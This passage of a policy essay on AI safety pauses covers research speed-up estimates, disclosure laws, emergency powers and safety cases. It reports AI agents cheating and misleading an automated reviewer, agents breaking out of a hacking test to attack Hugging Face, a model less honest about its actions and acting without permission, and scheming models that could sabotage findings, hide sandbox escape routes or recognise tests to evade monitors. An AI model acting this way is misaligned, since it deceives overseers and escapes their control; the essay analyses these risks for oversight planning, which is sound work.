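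Nobody has measured *s* for safety research, and it surely differs from task to task. Preparation can reduce it, since benchmarks built before the pause don't take up time during it. Extra staff can also help if the human part consists of reviews that several people can share. With *s* at 0.5 and *k* at 10, doubling the number of qualified reviewers would halve the time their part takes, and the window would hold ten months of research instead of 5.5. No increase in AI speed alone could add as much. But the reviewers have to be qualified, and training newcomers will initially take up experts' time.

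### What can absorb more people and compute

Developers can put extra AI labour to work within days on searching for security holes, fixing known faults, running more audits and reading transcripts. These tasks are easy to divide among many agents, and an agent can usually check whether it has succeeded. Engineers from product or infrastructure teams can help with sandboxes, access controls and monitoring because they already do similar work. Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap also assigns AI labour to verification technology, partly because people can check much of that work.

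Many small experiments need little compute. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study produced 1,601 methods, which took about 800 chip-hours to train at half an hour each. A cluster of 100,000 chips could supply that in about half a minute. Experiments on frontier models need far more, and some take a long time even with unlimited chips. If a fault appears only after an agent has worked for five days, researchers can fit at most 18 successive rounds of testing into 90 days. More chips would let them try more ideas in each round but wouldn't make the rounds shorter. Chen and colleagues fear that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

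Conceptual work is the hardest to speed up. Before a handoff, for example, somebody has to decide what would count as evidence that a model is not scheming, or whether good behaviour on today's tasks predicts good behaviour on tasks nobody can check. No benchmark settles such questions. An agent can write a hundred plausible answers overnight, but experts then have to read them and may disagree about which are right.

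Checking can also fail without anyone noticing. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) distinguishes between failing to find a way to align the next model and wrongly believing that one has been found. In the first case, the developer knows it has failed and can wait. In the second, the AIs doing the research produce a convincing argument with a serious error that neither they nor the people checking it notice, and the developer goes ahead. The paper argues that this could happen even if no model is trying to deceive anyone.

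If a safety case rests on ten independent findings, each 95% likely to be sound, the chance that all ten are sound is only about 60%. Having more copies of the same model check the findings may not catch the errors.

### When the AI researcher is not trustworthy

A scheming model could do more damage than one that makes random errors, because it could place its errors where they mattered most. It might do excellent work on nine findings and subtly spoil the tenth. People would then have to check everything, which would raise the human share of the work. In the table's terms, with *k* at 10, raising *s* from 0.1 to 0.5 reduces the yield of a three-month window from 15.8 months of research to 5.5. If checking a result takes an expert as long as producing it would have, the model saves almost no time.

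Today's agents already cheat occasionally. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, but eight tried to mislead the automated reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as the best for a fault came from cheating. However, the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection, and the reviewer was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that powered them. If that model were scheming, the reviewer might let through sabotage by other copies of itself.

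A developer that catches its best model scheming at the start of a pause could still use it, under close control, for tasks where engineers can reproduce each success, such as finding escape routes from a sandbox. The model might hide some of the routes it finds, so a search that reports none would be weak evidence that the sandbox is secure. For conceptual work, the developer would have to rely on people and on older models that it trusts more. A plan for the pause should therefore include an estimate of how much those older models can do.

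## Telling governments: what the laws require and what the proposals add

A developer that catches its best model scheming may not have to tell any government. California's law requires a developer to report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, but only if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Many alignment audits consist of such tests, so developers may not have to report the scheming they find in them.

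The EU and three American states have passed laws that make AI developers report to officials. Most of these duties concern harm that has already happened or a model that is about to go on sale. In a safety window, the most important model may have harmed nobody and may never be released outside the company.

### What a developer must already report

A developer's earliest duty under the EU's AI Act is to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10²⁵ training operations, or of learning that it will. Officials learn that a large model exists or is coming, but little about what it can do. They get more detail from developers who sign the Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. Signatories give the EU's AI Office their safety framework, a report on each new model and reports of serious incidents.

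The state laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" (AGORA's copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours (New York State Senate, *Section 1422 Reporting*, 2026). Illinois' SB 315 takes effect on the same day (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). It also allows 72 hours (Illinois Senate Republicans, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026), but only 24 hours in urgent cases (Illinois Senate Democrats, *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*).

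| Rule | What the developer reports | Deadline | Recipient | Models used only inside the company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A model above 10²⁵ operations | 2 weeks | European Commission | Unclear if the company never sells the model in the EU |
| EU code | Safety framework and updates | 5 business days after approval | AI Office | The framework must take them into account |
| EU code | Report on a new model | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | AI Office | No |
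| EU code | Serious incident | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cyber breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | During development, yes; unclear if the company never sells the model in the EU |
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; in the urgent case, a suitable authority such as the police | Yes |
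| California | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every 3 months, or another reasonable schedule the company chooses | Office of Emergency Services | Yes |
| New York | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | New office in the Department of Financial Services; in the urgent case, a suitable authority | Yes |
| New York | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every 3 months, or another schedule the office accepts | The same office | Yes |
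| Illinois | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours in urgent cases | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | Probably, as in the laws it follows |
| Illinois | Summary of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Regularly | Emergency management agency | Yes |

The summaries of internal risk are the closest American equivalent to briefing the government before the threshold. In both California and New York, they apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, a group that includes the leading companies. An earlier version of California's bill would have made companies publish their risk assessments, but lawmakers replaced that requirement with confidential summaries, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

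A summary every three months is too infrequent for a short window, because a three-month pause could begin and end without California officials hearing about it. If a company finished training a new model the day after sending a summary, and then observed a 14-day waiting period like Anthropic's, its researchers could start using the model to build a successor about 11 weeks before the next summary was due.

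The EU code has a different gap. Its signatories promise to assess risks throughout development, but the report on a new model is due only when the model goes on the market. A company that kept its best model for its own research could put off that report indefinitely, and the AI Office would have to rely on forecasts. The company's framework must estimate when it will have a model in a higher risk category than any so far. Its reports on models already on sale must describe how it plans to develop them over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems, and how more advanced models may differ. For the most capable models on sale, the company must normally update the report every six months, so a forecast could be half a year old.

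The fines are small for companies of this size. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. California lawmakers reduced their state's maximum from $10 million to $1 million. The rules on internal summaries cover only companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million, and $1 million is 0.2% of that.

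### How the deadlines fit the Hugging Face attack

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how much these deadlines depend on when a company discovers what its models have done. OpenAI's August report on the incident gives the main dates. The last three rows of the table below show when reports would have been due if each rule had applied and the attack had qualified. Each deadline runs from the day OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers.

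| Date | Event | Days since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July | OpenAI's agents begin the attack | 0 |
| 13 July | The attack ends | 2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that somebody has attacked it | 5 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible | 9 |
| 23 July | New York's 72-hour limit | 12 |
| 25 July | The EU code's limit for a serious cyber breach | 14 |
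| 4 August | California's 15-day limit | 24 |

The victim told the public four days before the developer knew it was involved. Cutting California's limit from 15 days to three would have brought the deadline forward by 12 days, but no limit that starts at discovery could have required a report in the first nine days. Anthropic found its own models' break-ins only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. New York's law helps a little, because its time limit starts once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, even if nobody has formally declared one. The EU code goes further by requiring signatories to watch police reports, the press and social media for incidents that may involve their models. A developer that did this would have had reason to check its own logs from 16 July.

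It is also doubtful that the attack would have counted as a critical safety incident in California or New York, whose laws define the term the same way. Loss of control of a model or theft of its weights counts only if it kills or injures somebody. The laws also count harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The remaining category is a model deceiving its developer to escape its controls, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour. OpenAI's agents were in a hacking test when they broke out, so lawyers could argue over whether it was that kind of test.

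The EU code fits this case better because it expressly lists cyberattacks and models that copy their own weights out of secure storage. It also applies when a developer considers it reasonably likely, but hasn't confirmed, that its model was involved. The initial report can be incomplete. The company then adds details at least every four weeks and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. This schedule suits a break-in because a company can confirm that one occurred long before it can explain what happened.

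Suppose an agent copied medical records from a public health-insurance website in a country outside the EU. The code might require the developer to report this to the AI Office within five days, and the American states might require nothing if nobody was hurt. Neither the code nor the state laws specifically require the developer to tell the government whose website the agent entered, although that government could do the most to protect the patients.

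### Telling officials before anything goes wrong

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a duty that starts earlier. It recommends that developers quickly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risk that arises or grows because AI has accelerated research. The duty would cover risks from models used only by the company's own staff. The paper came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants, and its authors work at American, Canadian and Chinese institutions, among others.

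Clymer and colleagues worry about what they call adaptation lag, in which a company's capabilities improve faster than governments can respond. When they wrote, the American and British AI institutes tested models only before outside release and had no way to track those used internally. Clymer and colleagues suggest continuous tests of internal models and interviews with technical staff, and say governments may need new legal powers to intervene quickly.

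They set two thresholds. A company reaches the first when losing its AI agents would hurt its software research more than laying off half of its engineers and researchers. As a rough illustration, suppose that output is proportional to staff and that AI multiplies each person's output by *k*. Without AI, the company would keep 1/*k* of its output, and with half its staff it would keep 1/2, so it crosses the threshold once *k* exceeds 2. Cotra estimated that *k* was about 10 for Anthropic. Even if that is three times too high, Anthropic has probably crossed the threshold.

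The duty to inform governments applies at the second threshold, which may be much higher than the first. At that point, AI agents could quickly improve, for example within a year, enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. They would need only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills and less than 100 times the compute that leading developers use for training. Clymer and colleagues are unsure whether AI will ever reach this threshold and propose no specific measure for it. They describe both thresholds as nonbinding communication tools, and the only deadline they give is "rapidly". A legislator using the recommendation would still have to define what triggers a report and how many days the company has to submit it.

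One practical option is to require companies to notify a named official within, say, 72 hours of finding that they have met one of their own thresholds. When Anthropic told investors in November that it had met its threshold for accelerated research, nothing had happened that the state laws would count as a critical safety incident. Companies might set vaguer thresholds or delay the finding, so the law would need something like New York's rule that the deadline runs from when the company has enough evidence.

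Developers could also brief governments before their staff start using a new model for research. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period leaves time for a briefing, but probably not for officials to run their own tests. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants would give a testing institute time to check the company's main claims. Preparing the briefing should not take long, because the developer has to test the model for its own purposes anyway.

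Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) show in *AI Emergency Preparedness* why governments shouldn't rely on a company's management alone for information. In one of their scenarios, a company's AI speeds up research two- or threefold, and the next model speeds it up tenfold. Some employees see a threat to national security and expect management to go ahead regardless, but they don't know which official to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. Wasil and colleagues recommend regular government interviews with employees, a hotline staffed by people who can recognise an AI emergency, and inspectors inside the companies, much like the embedded evaluators now at Anthropic.

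### What a useful briefing would contain

The EU code already lists much of what officials would want to know. A company must explain why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions they would no longer be. It must describe who or what influenced the decision to proceed. It must also report changes that affect its safeguards, such as people becoming less able to follow the model's reasoning. The code asks for at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so officials can see for themselves what a score means.

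For a briefing near the threshold, a developer should add how much of its research depends on the new model, how soon it expects the next one and how long it could wait. Officials would learn from the last figure how much time they have. The developer should also say what it wants the government to do. The EU code calls for such recommendations after an incident, and they would be at least as useful beforehand. A warning that a model may soon be able to break into hospital networks is hard to act on without a list of the vulnerable software, which would let a cybersecurity agency warn the hospitals that day.

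Such a list helps only if it reaches an official who can act on it. California's Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports and may pass them to the federal government, but it isn't required to. New York's office has similar discretion. A federal agency that could warn potential victims might therefore not learn of an incident, even if the developer had met every state deadline.

Wasil and colleagues want a federal emergency unit that would forecast dangerous capabilities, coordinate the departments and alert the president's national security advisers. A developer could brief such a unit, a testing institute that can check the developer's claims, and a cybersecurity agency that can protect likely targets. Those officials' legal powers would determine what they could order the company to do. New York's law adds a small but practical requirement that each large developer name three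 people whom officials can contact.

A briefing takes days to write, or perhaps a couple of weeks if outsiders check it. Preparing officials to receive it takes longer, because they may need security clearances, a safe way to receive the material and enough background to understand it. Wasil and colleagues recommend regular drills and written plans for particular emergencies, with triggers agreed in advance. A developer that waits until a pause to look for the right official could spend much of the pause making introductions.

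### Objections to early briefing

**Officials may leak secrets.** Every briefing adds people who could pass information to a rival or lose it to a spy. Under the state laws, California must limit access to the internal-risk summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and both California and New York exempt those summaries and the incident reports from public-records requests. Developers can also leave out the most valuable material. An official preparing for AI-driven cyberattacks needs to know what the model can do and when others may have one like it, but rarely needs to know how the company trained it. The EU code is riskier because it asks for information about new architectures and training methods that greatly improve efficiency. Some risk will remain regardless, because merely learning that a method worked may encourage a rival to look for it.

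Rival companies that agree on how long to delay their models run a real risk of breaking competition law. The risk is much smaller for a company that tells an agency about its own model, because it is making no agreement with a competitor. Officials can meet the companies separately and combine what they learn. A joint briefing, in which competitors heard one another's release plans, would need legal advice beforehand.

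**Officials may be unable to use the information.** The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter shared this worry in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They praised the AI Office's staff but said there were too few of them, that they were constantly working to urgent deadlines, and that nobody was assigned to follow the frontier of AI development. They wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, the whole team implementing the AI Act to grow to 200, and a separate unit to follow technical trends. More reports could make the shortage worse if nobody has time to read them.

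The reports can be short. California requires little more than the date of an incident, a plain description, why it qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The drafters also assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the safety chapter. A few well-prepared officials could probably handle urgent briefings from that many companies if someone else handled the ordinary paperwork. The drafters thought Britain's AI Security Institute had shown how to recruit such people, by approaching experts directly, paying far more than government usually does and hiring quickly.

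**A briefing may start a race.** Officials who learn that a company is close to transformative AI may conclude that their country has to get there first. They might press the company to shorten its pause, or take the model for military use. A foreign government that hears of the briefing may expect this and speed up its own programme. In Carlsmith's terms, the briefing could turn a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate if the other does, into a race.

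A developer's silence is unlikely to prevent this for long, since news like Anthropic's November announcement soon becomes public. A government that finds out from the press or its spies will hear about the advantage without the developer's evidence of the danger. The developer can at least present both, with test results that show what its safeguards fail to stop and a proposal for restraint that rivals could verify.

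Whether this works depends on who is in office and how they view the risk, neither of which a developer can control. Clymer and colleagues' recommendation also doesn't address the international part of the problem, because each company would inform only its own government. Washington and Beijing could both receive honest briefings about their own companies and still have to guess about the other country's. Wasil and colleagues recommend building channels between governments for urgent warnings about AI and holding unofficial talks about which capabilities to prohibit. The channels would have to exist before the first alarming briefing, since officials who have just learned that their country is ahead have little reason to build them.

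## Government emergency powers and crisis decisions

Officials who learn that a company is close to the threshold need legal power to act. American officials could probably cut off access to a model within hours, because they did so in June 2026. Stopping a company from training a model for its own use would be much harder, because no American law clearly allows it and the statutes that might are old and largely untested for this purpose.

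### The order of 12 June

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to end all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours.

The department did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks it most likely used export controls, which treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Officials can impose a licence requirement immediately, without public consultation, by sending a company an "is informed" letter. They had sent one to Nvidia in August 2022 to restrict chip sales to China and Russia (Bullock, Van Arsdale et al., 2024, *Existing authorities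 for oversight of frontier AI models*).

Nobody had used export controls to limit access to an AI model before. Rozenshtein finds the legal theory plausible but doubts that using a model remotely counts as an export, since the weights never leave the company's servers. The government's side said a tester had got around Fable's safeguards in a way that amounted to a working cyberweapon, while Anthropic said the tester had found a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. The department could act before anyone had settled this dispute.

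The letter cut off users but did not forbid training, so Anthropic's American staff could have kept building the next model. It also shut out foreign researchers who might have helped fix the problem. A government that wants a company to use a pause for safety work would need to exempt those researchers.

### American powers that might reach a training run

The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president direct industry for national defence, which Congress has since defined very broadly. Under Title I, the president can make companies accept contracts and put government orders ahead of other work, and can allocate materials, services and facilities. Bullock and colleagues describe two ways to use these powers against a training run. Officials could allocate scarce chips only to companies that met safety requirements, or order other companies to put different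 work first. A large enough order for computing time might leave a developer with few chips for training.

Either would be an extraordinarily aggressive use of the act. The government has not used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. During the pandemic, it used priority orders to get more masks and ventilators made. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) notes that courts are sceptical when agencies claim vast powers from ambiguous wording. He expects a company to obey under protest, because refusal can be a crime, and to immediately seek a temporary restraining order. Courts sometimes grant these within days, so a halt under the act could be very short.

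Most of the act also lapses unless Congress renews it. As of February 2026, the latest extension ran only to September, so officials who want to use Title I must first check that Congress has extended it again.

Title VII of the Defense Production Act is less dramatic but may be more useful. It lets the government demand information, and President Biden used it to obtain reports on large training runs. Lawyers also disagree about whether the act allowed this. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argued that parts of Biden's order went beyond the act. Bullock and colleagues found the main objections weak but thought open-ended reporting in peacetime was unusual.

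Title VII also lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies and protects the participants against antitrust suits. This would remove one obstacle to a joint pause by rivals, and the provision does not lapse with the rest of the act. However, the process is slow. When the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it for medical supplies in 2020, it held a public meeting in May and had an agreement in August. Companies that wanted to pause together for three months could need another three months to get permission, unless officials had prepared the agreement in advance.

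The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of most American sanctions, lets the president block dealings that involve a foreign country or national in an emergency that comes at least substantially from abroad. The law suits cases such as a foreign theft of model weights or a foreign customer renting American chips, but it is poorly suited to an American company training its own model in Texas.

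Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 comes closest to giving the president the power to close a data centre. In a national emergency, it lets the president close or seize devices that emit radio waves and could serve as navigation aids beyond five miles. Many computers arguably qualify, but servers connected by optical fibre may not. Bullock and colleagues think a president is unlikely to try using the section this way.

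### Europe and Britain

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to make the provider of a general-purpose model reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the AI Act regulates products and largely exempts research and development done before a model goes on the market. The Commission therefore probably could not recall a model that a company used only internally. It would also normally investigate before acting, which is hard to do in days.

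Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is much broader. If an emergency has begun or is about to, ministers can make regulations with the force of an Act of Parliament, including bans on particular activities and the seizure of property, provided the need is urgent and existing law is inadequate. To use these powers against a training run, ministers would have to show that it threatened serious damage to human welfare, such as deaths or the loss of power and communications. That would be difficult if the only evidence was a worrying audit. The regulations could bind Google DeepMind's staff in London but would not apply to data centres in America.

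| Power | Could it stop a training run inside a company? | How fast | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Not directly, though it could remove foreign staff | Hours | No fixed date |
| Defense Production Act, Title I | Perhaps, by giving the chips other work | Days | No fixed date for an order |
| Emergency Economic Powers Act | Only if the run involves foreigners | Days | After a year, unless the president renews the emergency |
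| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Perhaps, if courts treat servers as "devices" | Days | With the emergency |
| EU AI Act | Probably not | Weeks or months | No fixed date |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act | Yes, within Britain | Days | After 30 days, or sooner if Parliament does not approve |

The speeds are estimates, apart from the first, and assume that somebody has already drafted the order.

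### Two agendas for the first days

Wasil and colleagues say that within 48 hours of detecting an intelligence explosion, the US government should halt further development of the dangerous system, secure its weights, and bring AI and national security experts together. The government needs no special power to convene experts, but halting development requires either one of the doubtful powers described above or the company's consent. Securing the weights takes far longer than two days unless the company has already done most of the work.

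One scenario from Wasil and colleagues takes place during a safety window. A company stops development for at least a few months because its safeguards are not ready, and it plans to ask for government intervention if it cannot improve them. While officials and researchers are still discussing what to do, a foreign state steals the weights, probably with an insider's help. Officials then have few options, so Wasil and colleagues focus almost entirely on prevention in this case. The government might order a lockdown of the data centre or help the company's security staff.

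They speculate that over the following weeks and years, the United States would probably nationalise advanced AI development and seek a verifiable agreement with China. They admit that if no agreement were possible, the race between the two countries might leave scientists too little time for safety.

A second agenda, from September 2026, starts from the Cuban missile crisis. President Kennedy had about 15 advisers, incomplete information and only 13 days, too little time to negotiate a detailed treaty. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, by comparison, took three years to negotiate and two more to bring into force. On this view, a president who suddenly takes superintelligence seriously should first get a rough interim deal with China, checked with whatever is available, such as spies, satellites, inspectors and export records. The deal would allow time to develop better verification methods.

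Fewer than 100 people work full time on verifying limits on frontier AI, but a crisis might multiply the money and staff a hundredfold or more. The agenda puts inspection procedures and counts of where chips have gone first, because officials would need them in the first days of a crisis. Elaborate chip features and cryptographic proofs could wait until budgets grow.

That is sensible for software and paperwork but riskier for hardware. More money cannot make up for several lost years of chip design, as the work on SL5 shows. If the interim deal has to last until new chips reach data centres, someone should start designing them now.

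The comparison with Cuba also fails because the evidence would be less clear. Aerial photographs could show missile sites, but satellite images of a hot data centre cannot show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. An interim deal might therefore need inspectors from the start. But the president might have more than 13 days. The agenda's guess is that China would need 10 to 14 months to reach the point where American companies had stopped, partly because it could no longer learn from their newer models.

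### What exercises have found

Some crisis decisions can be rehearsed. In *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI, teams act as governments and AI companies, compete for an advantage, and negotiate. Its organisers reviewed 43 games played over four years and found that races between teams were destabilising. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them hold. Cybersecurity was repeatedly decisive, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

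RAND has run exercises on a narrower problem. Players act as the president's senior security advisers and respond to a devastating cyberattack from an unknown source. The right response depends heavily on whether a foreign state or an AI system acting alone is behind the attack, so players need technical analysis quickly. A real government would need the same, as the slow identification of the Hugging Face attackers showed.

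The results of such games partly reflect their designers' assumptions about how fast AI improves and what each side knows. The games are poor forecasts, but they can show officials that nobody knows whom to call or which agency is allowed to sign an order.

### What governments have set up by late 2026

On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its members include the vice-president and the defence secretary, and its reported charter names three vice chairs, from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). The force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a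 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) dates its start to mid-October, so the report should arrive around mid-February 2027.

The Force is an improvement because it brings together many of the people who would have to decide in a crisis. But its charter mainly calls for reviews and recommendations, including on whether companies should have to report security breaches. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, the Force is meant to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities", which leaves the legal gaps in place. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* notes that Trump announced the Force without saying what powers it would have. Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high", so he may be reluctant to recommend a halt.

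The Justice Department has its own task force, which serves as the department's point of contact with the Force. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes the task force's purpose as coordinating investigations and prosecutions and protecting American technology. The task force could help pursue someone who steals that technology, but it would be of little use in pausing a lawful training run.

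The administration also reviews some frontier models for up to 30 days before release under a scheme it calls voluntary. Haug Partners, a law firm, suggests that the president may lack the power to make developers take part without new legislation. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only. Even a compulsory pre-release review would miss models that developers use only internally.

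The United States and China agreed in September on a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Days later, Trump said he did not want to work with President Xi on governing AI. The two countries could still use the channel to warn each other that a model had escaped, but using it to negotiate a joint halt would require a change of policy.

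### What officials can improvise

AI Futures Project claims that the US government could already make companies slow frontier development with essentially no preparation. This is technically plausible because some crude rules are easy to write. For example, the group suggests that companies be allowed to automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. An official can apply such a rule by checking a date, without judging how dangerous each model is. The company would still need someone to monitor its computing jobs, and the government would still need a law that could survive an initial court challenge.

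**Legal drafts** need to be written before a crisis to be useful. The June letter shows that officials can send an order in an evening, but also that a hurried order leaves out important details. A prepared draft could exempt safety and security staff, let essential customers keep older models, and set an end date. Lawyers also need evidence ready for a judge, since a company could challenge the order in court within days.

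The government could **name officials** in advance at almost no cost. Past presidents have divided the Defense Production Act's Title I powers among six agencies, and Commerce, which also runs export controls, holds most of those relevant to computing. Its secretary is therefore the obvious person to sign orders, but the department would need technical advice from people who know the companies. Wasil and colleagues want a short guidebook with flowcharts, telephone numbers for the companies and cloud providers, and each agency's tasks. A small team could write a first version in a few weeks. The act also allows agencies to train a reserve of outside executives for emergencies, but as of 2024 no such unit was active.

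**Secure links** take longer to set up because both ends need equipment, cleared staff and practice. Slow messages added to the danger of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, and Washington and Moscow set up their hotline only the following year. An untested channel for AI incidents could cause similar delays.

Inspection methods are the hardest to improvise. Inspectors at a data centre have to know which logs to ask for, how a company might falsify them and how to tell training from ordinary use. They could practise now at a cooperative company. The evaluators already inside Anthropic are probably the closest to a trained team.

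### Powers that outlast the emergency

In October 2023, President Biden used an emergency that President Obama had declared over cyberattacks in April 2015 as the legal basis for new checks on foreign cloud customers. Under American law, a national emergency ends after one year unless the president renews it by publishing a notice. Congress can vote to end one early, but the president can veto that, as President Trump did in 2019 to keep his emergency over the border with Mexico.

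A government can use the same emergency power to stop a dangerous model or to make a model more dangerous. In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic because the company would not let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein thinks an order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would have a weaker legal basis than one that only changed the contract, but that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat alone changed the company's behaviour. In a crisis near the threshold, such pressure could also help a president to seize power.

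Rozenshtein wants Congress to write real standards and a defined process for switching off frontier models into law. Amodei had asked for something similar days before the June letter, including "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Such a law would also make it clearer to companies what they had to prove to get a model switched back on.

Time limits are the simplest safeguard. British emergency regulations lapse within seven days of reaching Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. Some members of Congress have proposed ending American emergencies after 30 days unless Congress votes to continue them. Under a 30-day limit, a 90-day pause would need two extensions, and Congress could end it before an audit was finished by refusing one. A law written for AI could allow a 90-day pause and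 require a vote to extend it. It could also forbid the government from using the halted model for its own purposes, so that nobody gained a military advantage by keeping the order in force.

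## Preparing the decision to proceed or stop

A legislature voting on whether to extend a 90-day pause, or a company board voting on whether to end one, needs to know its options. Before a safety window opens, somebody should write down those options, the evidence that would justify each, who has the authority to choose, and what happens if they cannot agree. The document need only be a few pages long, but writing it is much harder in the last week, when everyone can see which rule would favour the answer they want.

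A developer usually has more options than resuming or stopping. It can resume on a smaller scale, return to an earlier version of the model, or extend the pause for one more test. It can also resume with restrictions, as OpenAI did in ending its September pause, when it resumed training without internet access. A few days earlier, OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had done and more often went ahead without permission. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi reports that OpenAI still hoped to train later models from the same base.

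The usual way to fix criteria beforehand is an if-then commitment. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has a certain capability, certain safeguards must be in place, and the developer delays until they are. For example, if a model could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, ordinary users must not be able to get that help from it easily. People can accept such a rule without agreeing on how soon the danger will arrive. The rule also makes waiting the default when the safeguards are missing.

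Most of this benefit is lost if the criterion is vague. In August, OpenAI held back its largest training run to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Almost any new favourable result could meet that condition. An exception can have a similar effect. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out that OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

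### How a safety case works

Safety-critical industries already use safety cases to decide whether to proceed or stop, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies them to AI deployment and also to development, including training and fine-tuning. At the end of a pause, the developer's decision is usually about development. Each case covers only its stated use, so a case for training a model in a sealed environment does not justify giving the same model internet access.

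Suppose a developer wants to resume reinforcement learning for 30 days. Its main claim is that the model will not succeed in covertly working against its developers during that time. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research is testing four claims of this kind at OpenAI, and they can serve as the supporting claims here. The evidence and weaknesses in the table are illustrative.

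| Supporting claim | Evidence | How the claim could still be false |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | Review of the training tasks and scores | Reviewers missed tasks that rewarded cheating |
| Strong tests do not bring out subversion | Thousands of audit sessions | The model recognised the tests |
| The model has not attempted subversion in internal use | Monitoring logs | The monitors missed an attempt |
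| People could detect the reasoning behind subversion | Trials with deliberately planted plans | Real plans are harder to see than planted ones |

The argument connects these claims to the main one. If training gave the model no reason to subvert its developers, and neither tests nor daily use shows any sign of subversion, the model probably won't try. If it tries anyway, the monitors will catch the plan in time for staff to stop the run.

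The claim about detection is the weakest part of the case, and other parts depend on it. Clean logs are weak evidence if the monitors could not have noticed an attempt. Testers also rely partly on the model's reasoning to tell whether it recognised a test. If the monitors caught only 60% of the planted plans, the developer would have to improve the monitors or make a narrower claim about a shorter run with fewer tools.

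Apollo has a team of six working on its assessment for four months, so a developer with a three-month window would need to start such work beforehand. Apollo will also report which questions it could not assess, and a decision-maker should read that part first.

### What OpenAI wants shown before training continues

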